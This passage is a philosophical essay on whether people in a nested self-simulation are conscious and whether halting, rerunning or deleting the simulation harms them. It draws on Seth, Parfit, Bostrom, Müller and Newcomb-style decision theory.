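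Seth also explains why life might matter for experience. He argues that perception is the brain's best guess about what causes the signals it receives. Emotions and moods are guesses about the state of the body, and their main purpose is to keep it alive. This self-preservation extends down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves. If experience grew out of this process, a computer that only calculates what the process would do might not have any experience. Some people reply that a simulated rainstorm would feel wet to the people inside the simulation. Seth answers that this assumes simulated people can feel, which is the question in dispute.

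In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth concedes that he has no conclusive argument that consciousness has a biological basis. He appeals to the fact that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. But those creatures also all evolved and are made of carbon compounds, so the pattern can't show which shared feature matters. Kleiner objects in a commentary, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. A functionalist could add that the simulated man also has to eat and repair his cells, or he will die. For Seth, this is only a description of metabolism, since nothing in the computer gets digested.

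### How divided the experts are

In a 2020 survey, about 36 percent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, more than any other view. The 67 people with relevant expertise surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) were much more confident. Their median estimates were 90 percent that a computer could in principle have experiences and 65 percent that such a system will exist by 2100. Some of the 67 work on digital minds, and people who choose that subject may be more inclined than others to think such minds are possible. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites a poll from 2018 and 2019 in which two-thirds of the experts at a conference on consciousness thought that present or future machines could be conscious.

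Other experts are far more doubtful. In *Simulation Scenarios*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2025) gives a 10 percent chance that conscious, roughly humanlike simulated people are possible. Seth describes his own position as a minority view. According to Schwitzgebel's book draft *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Chalmers in 2023 gave about a 25 percent chance of conscious AI within a decade, whereas the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that conscious AI already exists.

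Much of this disagreement is about present or near-future AI, which is a poor guide to the operators' case. Someone who doubts that a chatbot is conscious because it works so differently from a brain could still believe that an exact simulation of a brain would be. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses experts' judgments of which relevant features AI language models have to calculate the probability that the models are conscious under each of several theoretical positions. An operator who did the same for simulated people would get a high probability from functionalism and a low one from Seth's view. Doubt about whether simulated people are conscious doesn't justify ignoring them. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, compares ignoring them to fumigating a sealed building after hearing what may have been a knock from inside.

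### The argument from one's own case

The operators have evidence that none of these experts had. They have discovered that they are simulated, and each of them is as sure of being conscious as anyone can be. An operator could therefore reason as follows:

1. I am conscious.
2. I am wholly simulated. Someone's host computes my brain as well as everything around me.
3. So a wholly simulated person can be conscious (from 1 and 2).
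4. The computation that produces the people in our simulation is the same as the one that produces me.
5. If the same computation produces two people, and their hosts don't differ in any way that matters for consciousness, then either both are conscious or neither is.
6. Our host and the host that runs us don't differ in any such way.
7. So the people in our simulation are conscious (from 1, 4, 5 and 6).
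8. People with the same conscious lives have the same moral standing.
9. So the people in our simulation have the same moral standing as I do (from 4 to 8).

If the argument's first two premises hold, the operator is herself a counterexample to Seth's view, because she has experiences even though her body has only ever existed as a calculation. The argument doesn't assume that functionalism is true.

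Seth reasons in the opposite direction. He points out that if computation isn't enough for consciousness, then the fact that we are conscious rules out that we are simulated. An operator who finds his case convincing should reject premise 2, and she can do so without denying that the object appeared. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes purely simulated people from biological beings like those in the film *The Matrix*, whose bodies lie in tanks while a computer feeds signals to their brains. An operator with a living brain in a tank would be conscious, but the people on her screen, who have no such brains, might not be.

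How plausible the tank theory is depends on what the operators have discovered. If they have only seen a window with a message in it, a tank explains that about as well as a complete simulation does. But a tank is a much worse explanation of what happens in the story. The researchers know that their program computes the brains on the screen from the laws of physics, and that the people with those brains do exactly what the researchers do. If the people above are running the same program, it computes the researchers' own brains too. If the tank theory were true, someone would have to look after billions of living brains, each of which always happened to do what a simulated brain would have done.

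The discovery could therefore change a sceptic's mind. Suppose an operator starts with Godfrey-Smith's 10 percent probability that conscious simulated people are possible, and judges that a conscious person is 20 times as likely to make this discovery if they are possible as if they are not. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 20:9, which is a probability of about 69 percent. The factor of 20 is only an example. If she thought that brains in tanks explained the discovery equally well, her estimate would stay at 10 percent.

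She could also doubt premise 1. The man on the screen says he is conscious too, and if the simulation is exact, he says it for the same reasons she does. A commenter in the forum thread *How to resist the fading qualia argument* argues that looking inward gives a biological brain no better reason to believe it is conscious than it gives a simulated one. If Seth is right and she is wholly simulated, she is not conscious, however certain she feels. Few people could believe that about themselves. If she could, she might still think it would be wrong for the people above to torture her, and she could then start the argument from "I have moral standing" instead of "I am conscious". Whatever gives her standing would also give it to the people below, provided it depends only on the computation and the host.

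Premise 6 is harder to defend, because the operators can't inspect the machine that runs them. Suppose integrated information theory is true, and the host at level 0 has special brain-like hardware for simulating human brains but uses an ordinary processor for everything else. The people at level 1 are then conscious. Their own host may have the same special hardware, but that host is a simulated object other than a human brain, so the ordinary processor at level 0 simulates it. That processor therefore computes the people at level 2, who are not conscious, although they say and do the same things as the people at level 1.

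In such a stack, the argument leads operators at level 1 to a false conclusion, because nobody at level 2 is conscious, though the people there would make the same argument. This exception applies only if the theory is true and the hardware at level 0 is of this mixed kind, and the operators can check neither. A functionalist would deny that the difference matters. Still, the possibility shows that conscious people in a simulation could themselves simulate people who aren't conscious, even in a stack of perfect copies.

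### If the people below are cruder

Premise 4 is true only if the simulation is an exact copy, which is unlikely given the limits on memory and energy. If the simulated people are simpler than the operators, the argument still supports step 3, so the operators can't dismiss them just because they are simulated. But whether they are conscious, and how much they matter, depends on what the program leaves out.

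Schwitzgebel and Garza's principle directs attention to differences in how people think and feel. Approximating the weather over an empty ocean makes no such difference to anyone, but replacing nerve cells with a rough rule might. Godfrey-Smith points out how much detail a simulation would need to include a hot shower, a skateboard crash or the feeling of breathing in smoke, since these involve sensations from all over the body. People in a less detailed simulation might have duller bodily sensations, or none. If Chalmers is right about Vulcans, they could lose all their pleasures and pains and still matter about as much as the operators do, whereas if Bentham and Singer are right, they would have no moral standing.

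Chalmers also thinks it arguable that beings with only minimal consciousness have only minimal moral standing. An operator who applies this to the people in her simulation has to accept that the people simulating her world might apply it to her. If her world is a simplified version of theirs, her experiences may lack things that theirs include, and she would have no way of noticing.

She does have an advantage over someone wondering about the mind of an animal or a stranger, because she can read the program and find out whether it computes what happens in each simulated brain or uses a shortcut whenever nobody is looking closely.

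### Look-up tables and recordings

One possible shortcut is a giant look-up table. Instead of simulating a woman's brain, the host could store a list of everything that might ever reach her senses, along with what she would do in response to each entry. The program would then find the right entry and move her body accordingly, and her friends in the simulation would never notice the difference.

Kanai and Ma show what the table lacks with a system of two memory cells, *x* and *y*, each holding 0 or 1. At each step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* takes the old value of *x* if the input is 0 or the opposite of that value if the input is 1. Only *x* is visible from outside. If both cells start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0 and 0, the visible values are 0, 0, 1 and 0. A table that lists the right output for every series of inputs would give the same result. But changing *x* to 1 in the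 original system after the first step makes the last visible value 1 instead of 0. The table has no *x* to change, because it matches the system's outputs without containing the parts that produce them.

On this account, the table doesn't realise the woman's mental organisation, so if consciousness depends on that organisation, she isn't conscious. A functionalist who looked only at outward behaviour would have to treat the table as equivalent to her. Kanai and Ma grant that their earlier version of functionalism had this consequence, which is why they now include internal mechanisms.

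Such a table would be enormous. Even if the woman received only one yes-or-no signal at each step, there would be about 10³⁰ possible series of 100 signals. The obvious way to fill in the table would be to simulate her responding to each series. So even if the table contained no one, making it might involve a vast number of conscious people.

A recording is a simpler case. Suppose the operators save every moment of a simulated Tuesday and later play it back on the screen. The man burns his hand again, but the burn doesn't cause him to pull it away. Each moment appears because it comes next on the recording, so altering one would leave the later ones unchanged. Kanai and Ma therefore don't count a playback as realising what it shows. But if the operators restart the simulation from its saved state on Monday night, the host works through the causes again, even if every event turns out exactly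 as before. If the man was conscious the first time, he is presumably conscious again when he burns his hand.

The line between playing back a recording of a simulation and running the simulation is less clear than it looks. Suppose an engineer connects the playback to a complete working simulation that stays idle unless something departs from the recording. The combined machine would now respond correctly to any change, but if nothing changes, the added part never runs. It seems strange that an idle part should determine whether anyone feels pain. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a similar problem in 1989 with an imaginary machine called Olympia. Anyone who thinks that consciousness depends partly on what a system *would* have done has to accept that the idle part can make this difference or explain why their view doesn't imply it.

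### A test that could clear some programs

In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky proposes a way to make progress without a full theory of consciousness. He is concerned with AI systems that predict human behaviour by modelling people. A sufficiently accurate model might itself be a person, and the system might create and discard billions of such models while looking for the best one.

His solution is a test that must return 1 for every program that is a person and may return either 0 or 1 for any other program. A result of 0 therefore guarantees that the program isn't a person, while a result of 1 means only that it might be. Programmers could use several such tests, and a 0 from any of them would be enough to rule out a person. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a test, because the test doesn't have to classify every program correctly and can return 1 in uncertain cases.

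A useful test is hard to find. One that always returns 1 never wrongly clears a person, but it never clears anything else either. Yudkowsky admits that he has only trivial tests like this one. When a commenter asked why an advanced AI couldn't work out the answer itself, he replied that it would have to learn to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious in the process. Another commenter objected that being a person might be a matter of degree, which a test that returns only 0 or 1 can't express. Operators would face this problem if their simulation contained simplified people.

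Operators who run an exact copy of their own world can check any proposed test of personhood against themselves. If the test finds no person in the program that computes the people on the screen, it also finds none in the program that computes the operators, since the two programs are the same. An operator who is sure that she is a person, and that this program is all there is to her, then knows that the test is wrong. So she can't expect any reliable test to clear an exact copy for shutdown. In a cruder simulation, a reliable test might clear some background figures, such as a crowd that the program moves using a lookup table.

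## Would turning it off kill the people inside, even if identical people survive elsewhere?

Suppose the people in the simulation are conscious and have moral standing. A woman at level 2 is halfway through a sentence when the operators at level 1 halt the host. She feels no pain or fear, and nobody in her world is left to mourn her. If the operators restart the host, she finishes the sentence. If they never do, it is less clear what has happened to her, especially if an identical woman at another level finishes the same sentence.

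### Pausing, stopping and deleting

A person in the simulation can't notice a pause and loses nothing from the pause itself, but she can lose something indirectly. If the host computer can run only for a limited time, perhaps because the operators' sun is dying, a year's pause may leave less time to compute the rest of her life. And if she has been exchanging letters with an operator, that operator will be dead after a pause of a century.

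Going back to an earlier save is different because it may not bring the same people back. Suppose the operators halt the simulation on Friday and restart it from Monday's save. If nothing in the simulation happens by chance and nothing entered from outside during the week, the host computes the same four days again and reaches the same Friday. But if an operator gave a simulated woman a letter on Wednesday and doesn't do so again, the second Friday differs from the first, and nobody remembers the letter. The woman who read it won't come back unless the operators also saved the first Friday's state.

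By the same reasoning, deletion need not be permanent. In qntm's story, operators who had deleted every saved state could rerun the simulation from the Big Bang, repeat their interventions at the right moments, and arrive at the same woman halfway through the same sentence. Some people define death as the irrecoverable loss of the information that makes someone who they are. By that definition, deleting the saved state kills nobody as long as someone keeps the program, the starting state and a record of the interventions. If the simulated physics involves chance, the operators would also need a record of every chance event, because without one a second run would probably produce different people.

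This definition gives a strange result for a saved state that nobody will ever resume. Suppose the operators stop the simulation, put the disk in a cupboard and forget about it. Fifty years later the disk goes to a landfill, where the data decay. By this definition, the woman dies in the landfill. That seems too late, because if nobody was ever going to restart her, she lost the rest of her life when the host stopped. Similarly, if a hospital never woke a patient from general anaesthetic, it would be odd to tell her family that nothing bad had happened to her because her brain was intact.

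Suppose the woman would have lived another 40 years, and keeping the disk leaves a 10 percent chance that someone will resume the simulation and let it run that long. Stopping the simulation then deprives her of 36 years on average, and deleting it deprives her of all 40. That is a good reason to keep the disk, but it doesn't make stopping harmless. The operators' intentions affect how we judge them, because halting a machine to move it to a safer building is different from halting it to be rid of it. But if the van crashes on the way and destroys the machine, the woman loses the same 40 years, whatever the operators intended.

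### Whether losing a future is a harm

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death is not present, and when death is present we no longer exist. He held that only what a person feels can be good or bad for them, and the dead feel nothing. People often resist this argument because of what surrounds a death, such as illness, fear and the grief of others. Turning off a whole world without warning involves none of these, so the argument applies to it at least as well as to any other death.

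The main alternative is the *deprivation account*, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel defended in 1970. On this account, death is bad because the person loses the good things they would otherwise have had, even though being dead doesn't feel like anything. How bad a death is depends on how the person's actual life compares with the one they would have had if they had not died then. If the woman at level 2 would otherwise have lived another 40 years, she loses those years.

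Epicureans ask when this harm occurs, since the woman has lost nothing before she dies and no longer exists to suffer the loss afterwards. The harm can't even have a date in her own calendar, because simulated time ends when the simulation halts. Nagel denied that every misfortune has to happen to someone at a particular time. He also thought something can be bad for a person who never feels its effects, such as a man whose friends betray him behind his back.

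The researchers in the story are afraid that someone will turn them off. If Epicurus is right that death harms nobody, they have nothing to fear, so a researcher can't consistently dread her own shutdown and cite him to excuse the one she is about to cause. A researcher without that dread could apply the view consistently, but she would have to accept that a painless murder doesn't harm its victim. She might still think murder is wrong because it overrides the victim's wish to live, but the woman at level 2 presumably wants to live too.

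On the deprivation account, the size of the harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the host was going to run out of memory next week, turning it off today deprives the people inside of a week of life. If the rest of their lives would have been nothing but suffering, they lose nothing. The account counts only people who already exist, but turning the simulation off also prevents future births. Whether that is a further loss depends on whether there is any moral reason to create happy people. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss the view that we have duties only to existing people in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. A strict version would imply that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and they expect most people to reject it for that reason.

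Shulman and Bostrom also consider what happens if people who run digital minds keep deleting them to make room for newer ones. Such a mind could begin as a psychologically mature adult, able to live for a very long time, and be deleted within days. They point out that fast turnover is worse if death is bad in itself, and not only because of the life it cuts off. Suppose one host runs 1,000 people for 40 years, while another runs ten successive populations of 1,000 people for four years each. Both produce 40,000 years of life, but the second produces 10,000 deaths instead of 1,000.

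### The argument that nobody dies

In the story, everyone in the simulation also has duplicates at other levels. A *duplicate* is a person whose mental life is exactly the same as another's up to a given moment. In an online discussion of the story in 2010, one reader argued that nobody would die even if the operators at every level below the top turned off their machines. The argument goes roughly as follows:

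1. Every world in the stack starts in the same state and follows the same laws, with no chance events.
2. So until someone interferes, each person has an exact duplicate at every level, and all these duplicates are the same person.
3. When the object appears everywhere except at level 0, each person splits in two. One version lives at level 0, and the other lives at all the levels below.
4. If the lower levels end a day later, the version at level 0 goes on living and lacks only the last day's memories.
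5. For the people below, this is the same as forgetting a day and finding themselves at level 0, so nobody dies.

The reader then noticed a mistake. Level 1 would survive, because only the operators at level 0 can end it, and they have seen no object to frighten them. This correction helps the argument. The people at level 2 have surviving duplicates at level 1 who also remember the object, so they don't lose even a day. The missing day matters only if the operators at level 0 turn off their own simulation.

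Another reader replied that levels 0 and 1 have diverged. People at level 1 who have just learned that they live in a simulation may have quarrelled, prayed or proposed marriage since then, and turning off their world ends the people who did those things. The reader who proposed the argument had compared such a loss to forgetting a day, and another defender said it would at worst be like losing the memory of the last few days. These comparisons are plausible soon after the object appears, but less so as time passes. After twenty years, small differences between the worlds will have led to different conceptions, so level 1 will contain young adults who have no duplicates at level 0, and step 4 is false of them.

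A further objection is that level 0 may have been different from the start. If the worlds near the top differ, as one of the story's characters guesses, the people below may have no counterparts at level 0, and turning off the simulation could destroy the only versions of them that exist. A defender answered that every level should be identical because the researchers used their own physical laws and Big Bang. But this shows only that the world *below* the researchers is a copy of theirs. The object arrived just as the researchers made one themselves, which is some evidence that the people above also copied their own world, but it shows the researchers very little of the world outside the sender's laboratory.

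Someone else in the discussion suggested that the stack might have no top. In that case, if the operators at every level turned off their machines, every level would end, and no duplicates would survive.

### Whether a duplicate is enough

Step 5 treats the survival of a duplicate as one's own survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit gives the best-known defence of something like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a machine that scans a man on Earth and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds a replica with all his memories. In one version, the scanner leaves the original alive but damages his heart, so he will die within days while his replica lives on. The two men can talk to each other, so they are not one person in the ordinary sense. Parfit argues that the man on Earth should still regard his situation as about as good as ordinary survival. In Parfit's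 view, what matters is that someone will have the man's memories, intentions and character, even if that person isn't him.

Parfit compares the man's last days to taking certain sleeping pills, which leave people awake for a while but with no later memory of the last half-hour. Someone lying in bed after taking one knows nobody will remember what he is thinking now, but he doesn't think falling asleep will kill him. The people at level 1 would be in a similar position if the operators at level 0 turned off the machine a day after the object appeared, because each has a counterpart who remembers everything except that day.

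Parfit's replica on Mars remembers the man's life because the scanner copied him, but nobody has copied a woman at level 1 into level 0. Her duplicate's memories come from the duplicate's own life and would be the same if level 1 had never existed. Parfit allowed that any cause, however unusual, might carry memories and intentions from one person to another, but nothing passes between these two women. They match only because their worlds started in the same state and follow the same laws. Someone could reply that the match is all that matters, in which case a stranger in a distant galaxy who happened to have the same memories would replace her just as well as the duplicate would.

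It is also unclear how close a match has to be for someone to survive. In *Algorithmic idealism*, the physicist Müller (2025) imagines a series of copies that each differ very slightly from the one before and gradually become less like the original. If the worlds in a stack differ in this way, a man at level 100 might have a near-duplicate at level 99, who has one at level 98, and so on up to a stranger at level 0. If a near-duplicate is enough for survival, the man survives as long as level 99 does. But if only level 0 survives, he seems to be dead, and no particular step in the series marks the change.

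A self-simulation on an ordinary computer has to lag behind the world it copies, which gives the simulated people better duplicates than those in the story. When it is Thursday for the operators and Tuesday in the simulation, a man inside has a duplicate above who has all his memories and has also lived through the next two days. If the operators have never interfered with the simulation, no memories are lost when they turn it off. But the duplicate would have lived through Wednesday either way, so the shutdown reduces the number of men who live through it from two to one. Whether the shutdown takes anything away depends on whether a second man living through the same Wednesday would have added anything.

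### Whether two copies have twice the experience

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether there are two experiences or only one when two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. He calls the first answer *Duplication* and the second *Unification*. He separates this from the question of how many people there are, since one person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might share one. So even if step 2 is right and all the duplicates are the same person, turning off one of them might still reduce the amount of experience in the world.

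Bostrom defends Duplication by arguing that Unification has unacceptable implications. If Unification is true, making an exact copy of a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so the pain is no reason not to make the copy. The universe also seems likely to be infinite, and in an infinite universe chance would produce every possible state of a human brain somewhere. Every possible human experience would then occur whatever anyone did, so if Unification is true, nobody could cause or prevent any pain. Bostrom thinks we should reject this conclusion. A hiker who leaves an injured man to die in the woods is not excused because a hiker on some distant planet is rescuing a man exactly like him.

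He also argues that Unification would undermine science in such a universe. Suppose the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. Because instruments sometimes fail, some observers measure 3.1, but far more measure 2.7, so measuring 2.7 is evidence that the temperature is 2.7. If identical experiences count only once, however many brains have them, the two readings are equally common and the measurement is no longer evidence. Under Unification, a brain might also stop producing experience this evening merely because it had entered a series of states that another brain went through long ago.

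The only published defence of Unification that Bostrom found is by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical signals. A surgeon swaps small matching parts of the brains, one pair at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of the brains, you don't move at any point, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, and that nobody needs to decide which brain ended up where.

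He shows that Unification has consequences that are hard to accept, but he doesn't prove it false. He concedes that its supporters could look for a way to avoid these consequences without accepting Duplication, but he expects any such way to be less natural than accepting it.

If Duplication is true, the operators also need to know how many copies their host is running, which Bostrom shows can be hard to count. He imagines a computer made of copper wire that runs a conscious mind. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation down the middle of every wire and component, then pulls the two halves apart, leaving two computers running the same program. Bostrom argues that the second stream of experience begins when the insulation goes in, because from then on each half would respond independently. Before that, if something blocked one half of a wire, the current would flow through the other half.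 If each small component is doubled but its outputs rejoin before the next one, there is still only one mind.

Many computers do the same work twice to catch errors. Suppose the host does this and the operators switch off one of the two copies to save electricity. Nothing changes on the screen. On Bostrom's account, the operators have ended one of two streams of experience for everyone in the simulated world if the copies were running independently, but not if the copies combined their results after every small operation.

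In intermediate cases, Bostrom thinks there could be a fractional amount of experience, such as 0.85 of a mind. This could happen if the insulation lets signals through at random, or if each component works only with a certain probability and the run happens to go perfectly. The person would notice no difference. A pain would feel just as bad, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

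### Counting the loss in three identical worlds

Suppose the operators run three identical worlds at once, A, B and C. Each has 1,000 people who would live another 40 good years, which is 40,000 years of life per world and 120,000 in total. The operators permanently stop C, while A and B continue and stay identical.

| View | Who dies | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Epicurus | the 1,000 people in C | nothing that is bad for them |
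| Deprivation account, with each duplicate a separate person | the 1,000 people in C | 40 years for each of them, 40,000 in all |
| Parfit, if a matching duplicate is enough | the 1,000 people in C, but with something about as good as survival | little for each person, though total experience falls by 40,000 years if Duplication is true |
| Duplicates are one person, and Duplication is true | nobody | 40,000 of the 120,000 years of experience |
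| Duplicates are one person, and Unification is true | nobody | nothing |

Suppose the operators then stop B and, after that, A. Under Duplication, each of the three shutdowns removes 40,000 years of experience. Under Unification, the first two remove none and the third removes 40,000 years. If a separate team ran each world, each team could turn off its own believing that the other two would continue, and no one would survive.

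Unification also excuses a shutdown only if the people's experiences would have stayed identical to those of their copies elsewhere. Suppose the operators put a letter in world C on Monday, everyone there reads about it, and the operators stop C on Tuesday. If C had kept running, its people would have had experiences that nobody in A or B will ever have, so all 40,000 years are lost on either view.

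In the story, only a small inner circle has seen the object, so at first most people at level 1 have exactly the same experiences as their duplicates at level 0. The two worlds then diverge as the effects of the object spread, through what the researchers say and even through the air it displaces. If the operators at level 0 turned off level 1 a minute after the object appeared, they might be excused under Unification for turning off almost everyone there, but after a year they probably wouldn't be excused for turning off anyone.

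### Whether a simulation is like the digits of pi

In another online discussion, a commenter said that turning off a simulation harms no one, even if the people inside have no duplicates. He compared it to turning off a computer after it has printed the first 47,397,123 digits of pi. The later digits are the same whether or not anyone computes them, so the owner loses only the chance to see them. In the same way, he argued, the laws and starting state of a simulated world already fix everything that happens in it, so turning off the computer only stops the operators from watching. In the forum thread *Consciousness of simulations and uploads a reductio*, someone reports coming to a similar view, that consciousness is what it feels like to be inside a logically consistent description of a mind, even if nothing ever carries it out.

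Others in the discussion objected that one could say the same of shooting somebody. The commenter answered that a shooting is an event in the victim's world, where the victim bleeds and the body stiffens. Stopping the host computer causes no such event in the simulated world. Its laws don't lead to a Tuesday on which everyone vanishes, and anyone who continued the computation would find an ordinary Wednesday. This is a real difference between a shutdown and a murder, but it depends on the laws fixing a single history, as they do in the story. If the simulated physics involves chance, many Wednesdays are possible, and none is already fixed as the woman's future in the way the next digit of pi is fixed.

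The comparison also assumes that experiences exist in the way digits do, but that kind of existence may not be enough. The writer Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library containing every possible book, and therefore every diary that anyone has ever burned. As a commenter pointed out, this is little comfort to someone who has lost a diary, because finding it there would take as much work as writing it again. People who want to go on living may likewise want more than for a description of their future to exist among all possible descriptions.

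If the view is right, it excuses far more than turning off a simulation. Every torture that a computer could simulate already exists among the possible histories, so operators who simulated one would add no suffering to the world. Bostrom rejected Unification because of a very similar consequence. The commenter could accept it, since he thinks operators are only viewers, but few people would be willing to run such a program because of that argument.

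### Müller's algorithmic idealism

Müller reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical theory he calls *algorithmic idealism*. It describes what someone should expect to experience next, whereas most physical theories describe what exists and how it behaves. Müller's theory rests on two postulates.

The first concerns *self states*. A self state is an abstract pattern that includes everything about a person at one moment, such as their experiences and memories, conscious or not. It doesn't include facts that have left no trace in them, such as the shape of a crater they have never seen. Müller postulates that at every moment a person *is* such a pattern, and that everything that can be said about their past and future depends on it alone. So if the same pattern occurs in a brain on a planet and in a computer, the person isn't located in either.

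The second postulate is that one self state follows another at random, with the probabilities that an ideal method of induction would assign. Induction means predicting the future from regularities in the past. People normally use it to decide what to believe, but Müller makes it a law about what happens to them.

In his simplest version, the *bit model*, a self state is a string of zeros and ones, and the next state adds one bit to the end. The chance of each possible next bit depends on what a universal computer would output if its program were chosen by tossing coins. A program of ℓ bits has probability 2^−ℓ, so short programs count for much more than long ones. If M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x, the chance that the bit b comes after x is M(xb)/M(x). After n ones, for example, the chance that the next bit is a zero is roughly 1/n for most n, so the longer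 a pattern has lasted, the more likely it is to continue. If a computable process is producing the bits, these predictions almost certainly approach the true probabilities as the string grows. Someone whose past looks like life in a world with simple laws will therefore very probably go on having experiences that fit those laws.

Müller applies this to a simulated woman called Charlie, who lives in a simple world on someone's desktop computer. The simulation is *closed*, meaning that nobody interferes with it. Charlie's self state contains so much information about her world that its laws are the best explanation of it. If the owner turns off the computer, Charlie disappears from the screen. But the shutdown doesn't change her self state at that moment, and what she experiences next depends only on that state, so she goes on living in her world. The shutdown makes only a minute difference,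 because it changes the prediction of only one of the many programs that predict her future, the one that computes the owner's world with the computer in it.

If this is right, turning a closed simulation on or off makes almost no difference to the people in it, so an operator has little reason to leave it running for their sake. Müller's earlier paper *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017) argues that running such a simulation has almost no consequences for what anyone experiences.

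An *open* simulation, in which the operators interfere, is different. Suppose the owner puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house. Under the laws of her world, no rabbit would appear, so Charlie herself probably goes on in a world without one. Müller calls the woman on the screen who sees the rabbit a *probabilistic changeling*. She is as conscious as Charlie was and remembers Charlie's life, but Charlie was very unlikely to become her.

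The researchers in the story have put an object in their simulation, so it is open. They have also received one, and now remember an event that the laws of their world can't explain. The best explanation of that memory may well be a larger world with a computer in it. Müller accepts that people can be effectively inside a simulation when information from outside has leaked into it. So his result for closed simulations doesn't show that the researchers would survive if someone turned off the simulation they are in.

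His more technical paper *Law without law* (2017) considers a case closer to theirs. Alice gives her friend Bob a 99 percent chance of being hit by a meteorite. In the bit model every self state has a successor, so Bob can't experience an end. Something else happens to him instead, though the model can't be used to predict what. The paper treats this apparent immortality as probably an artefact, because in the bit model strings only grow and nobody forgets anything. It speculates that in a better model the impact might erase much of Bob's memory and restart his journey through the self states, which most people would call dying.

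### Why this is not a finding of physics

No outsider could observe whether a simulated person like Charlie continues after a shutdown, because the operators see a dark screen either way. Müller argues that a theory that succeeds in ordinary situations, where everyone can check the results, deserves some trust in situations where only one person can. But in ordinary situations his theory is supposed to make the same predictions as standard physics, so its success there is no reason to prefer it to the view that Charlie needs a computer to continue.

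The disputed step is the first postulate. McQueen and Müller (2026) point out in *Realism about the external world* that many philosophers agree that a person is a kind of pattern, but most of them add that the pattern has to be realised in a particular brain at a particular place. Anyone who keeps that addition will conclude that Charlie ends when the last thing that realises her pattern stops. McQueen, a philosopher who believes in an external physical world, and Müller wrote the paper together as opponents, and they disagree about whether the theory is coherent.

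The mathematics doesn't settle this. The theorems concern the bit model, which Müller regards as preliminary because it doesn't allow for forgetting, and real people forget things. He is still looking for a version that does, and for the theory in general he offers plausibility arguments. In his review *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024, revised August 2026), Sienicki accordingly classes the claim about shutdowns as a prediction that depends on the theory, without independent support from physics or computer science. He also warns that ending a simulation isn't shown to be morally harmless just because the theory allows some continuation. That conclusion would need further premises about welfare, identity and moral standing, which the theory doesn't supply.

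Operators could still give the theory some weight. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is true and that the people in her simulation would carry on unharmed. If turning off the machine would otherwise take 40,000 years of life from them, she should still expect them to lose 38,000.

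## If every level faces the same choice, does turning yours off turn you off?

The researchers in the story leave their machine running because they fear for their own lives. But turning off a machine ends only the levels below it, so no one can cause their own world to end by turning off theirs.

The researchers fear what pressing it would reveal. If the people at level 4 have the same thoughts as the people at level 5, and the operators at level 5 decide to turn off their machine, those at level 4 have presumably decided to turn off theirs too. This is a *correlated choice*, one that tends to match someone else's because both come from the same reasoning, though neither causes the other. (This assumes for now that nobody above is watching, since operators who respond to what they see would be an ordinary causal danger.) Decision theorists have argued since 1969 about whether such a correlation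 gives anyone a reason to choose differently.

### Two boxes and two prisoners

The argument began with *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published that year. A woman sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, or left it empty if he expected her to take both.

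Under *causal decision theory*, people should choose the act with the best effects. Her choice can't change what is in the boxes, and taking both gets her $1,000 more either way, so she should take both. Under *evidential decision theory*, people should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If she takes only the opaque box, the million is very probably there, and she can expect $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 if she takes both. So she should take only the opaque box.

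*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a *prisoner's dilemma* in which a woman and her psychological twin, in separate rooms, must each cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason in the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other does, so two causal decision theorists both defect and get $1,000 each. Two evidential decision theorists both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

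In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis argued that the two puzzles are the same. One way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of her in a replica of her situation and see what it chooses. Lewis allowed that the replica could be a flesh-and-blood duplicate, a small working model or a pattern of bits in a computer. Another person in the same situation is also a replica, though usually a poor one. Each prisoner therefore faces a Newcomb problem in which the other prisoner's choice serves as the prediction. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objected that the beliefs players need to face one problem conflict with those they need to face the other. Céspedes defended Lewis in *There are replicas and replicas* (2013).

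The operators don't need to settle that dispute, because a stack is more like Newcomb's problem than the prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner can hurt the other, but the operators at level 5 can do nothing to level 4. An operator's "million" is the survival of her world, which she gets only if her replica above leaves the machine on. Her "thousand" is whatever she would gain by turning off her own machine.

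Lewis sided with the causal decision theorists. He thought it rational to defect no matter how alike the two prisoners are, or how certain they are that they will choose alike, because one prisoner's choice doesn't affect the other's. An operator who agrees with him will say that turning off her simulation doesn't affect whether the people above her turn off theirs.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that players in this situation should cooperate. Economists and game theorists already called people who defect "rational", so he called his own kind of thinker *superrational* in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983). Superrational players recognise that their positions are symmetric and expect to reach the same answer. They therefore compare only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike, and pick the best.

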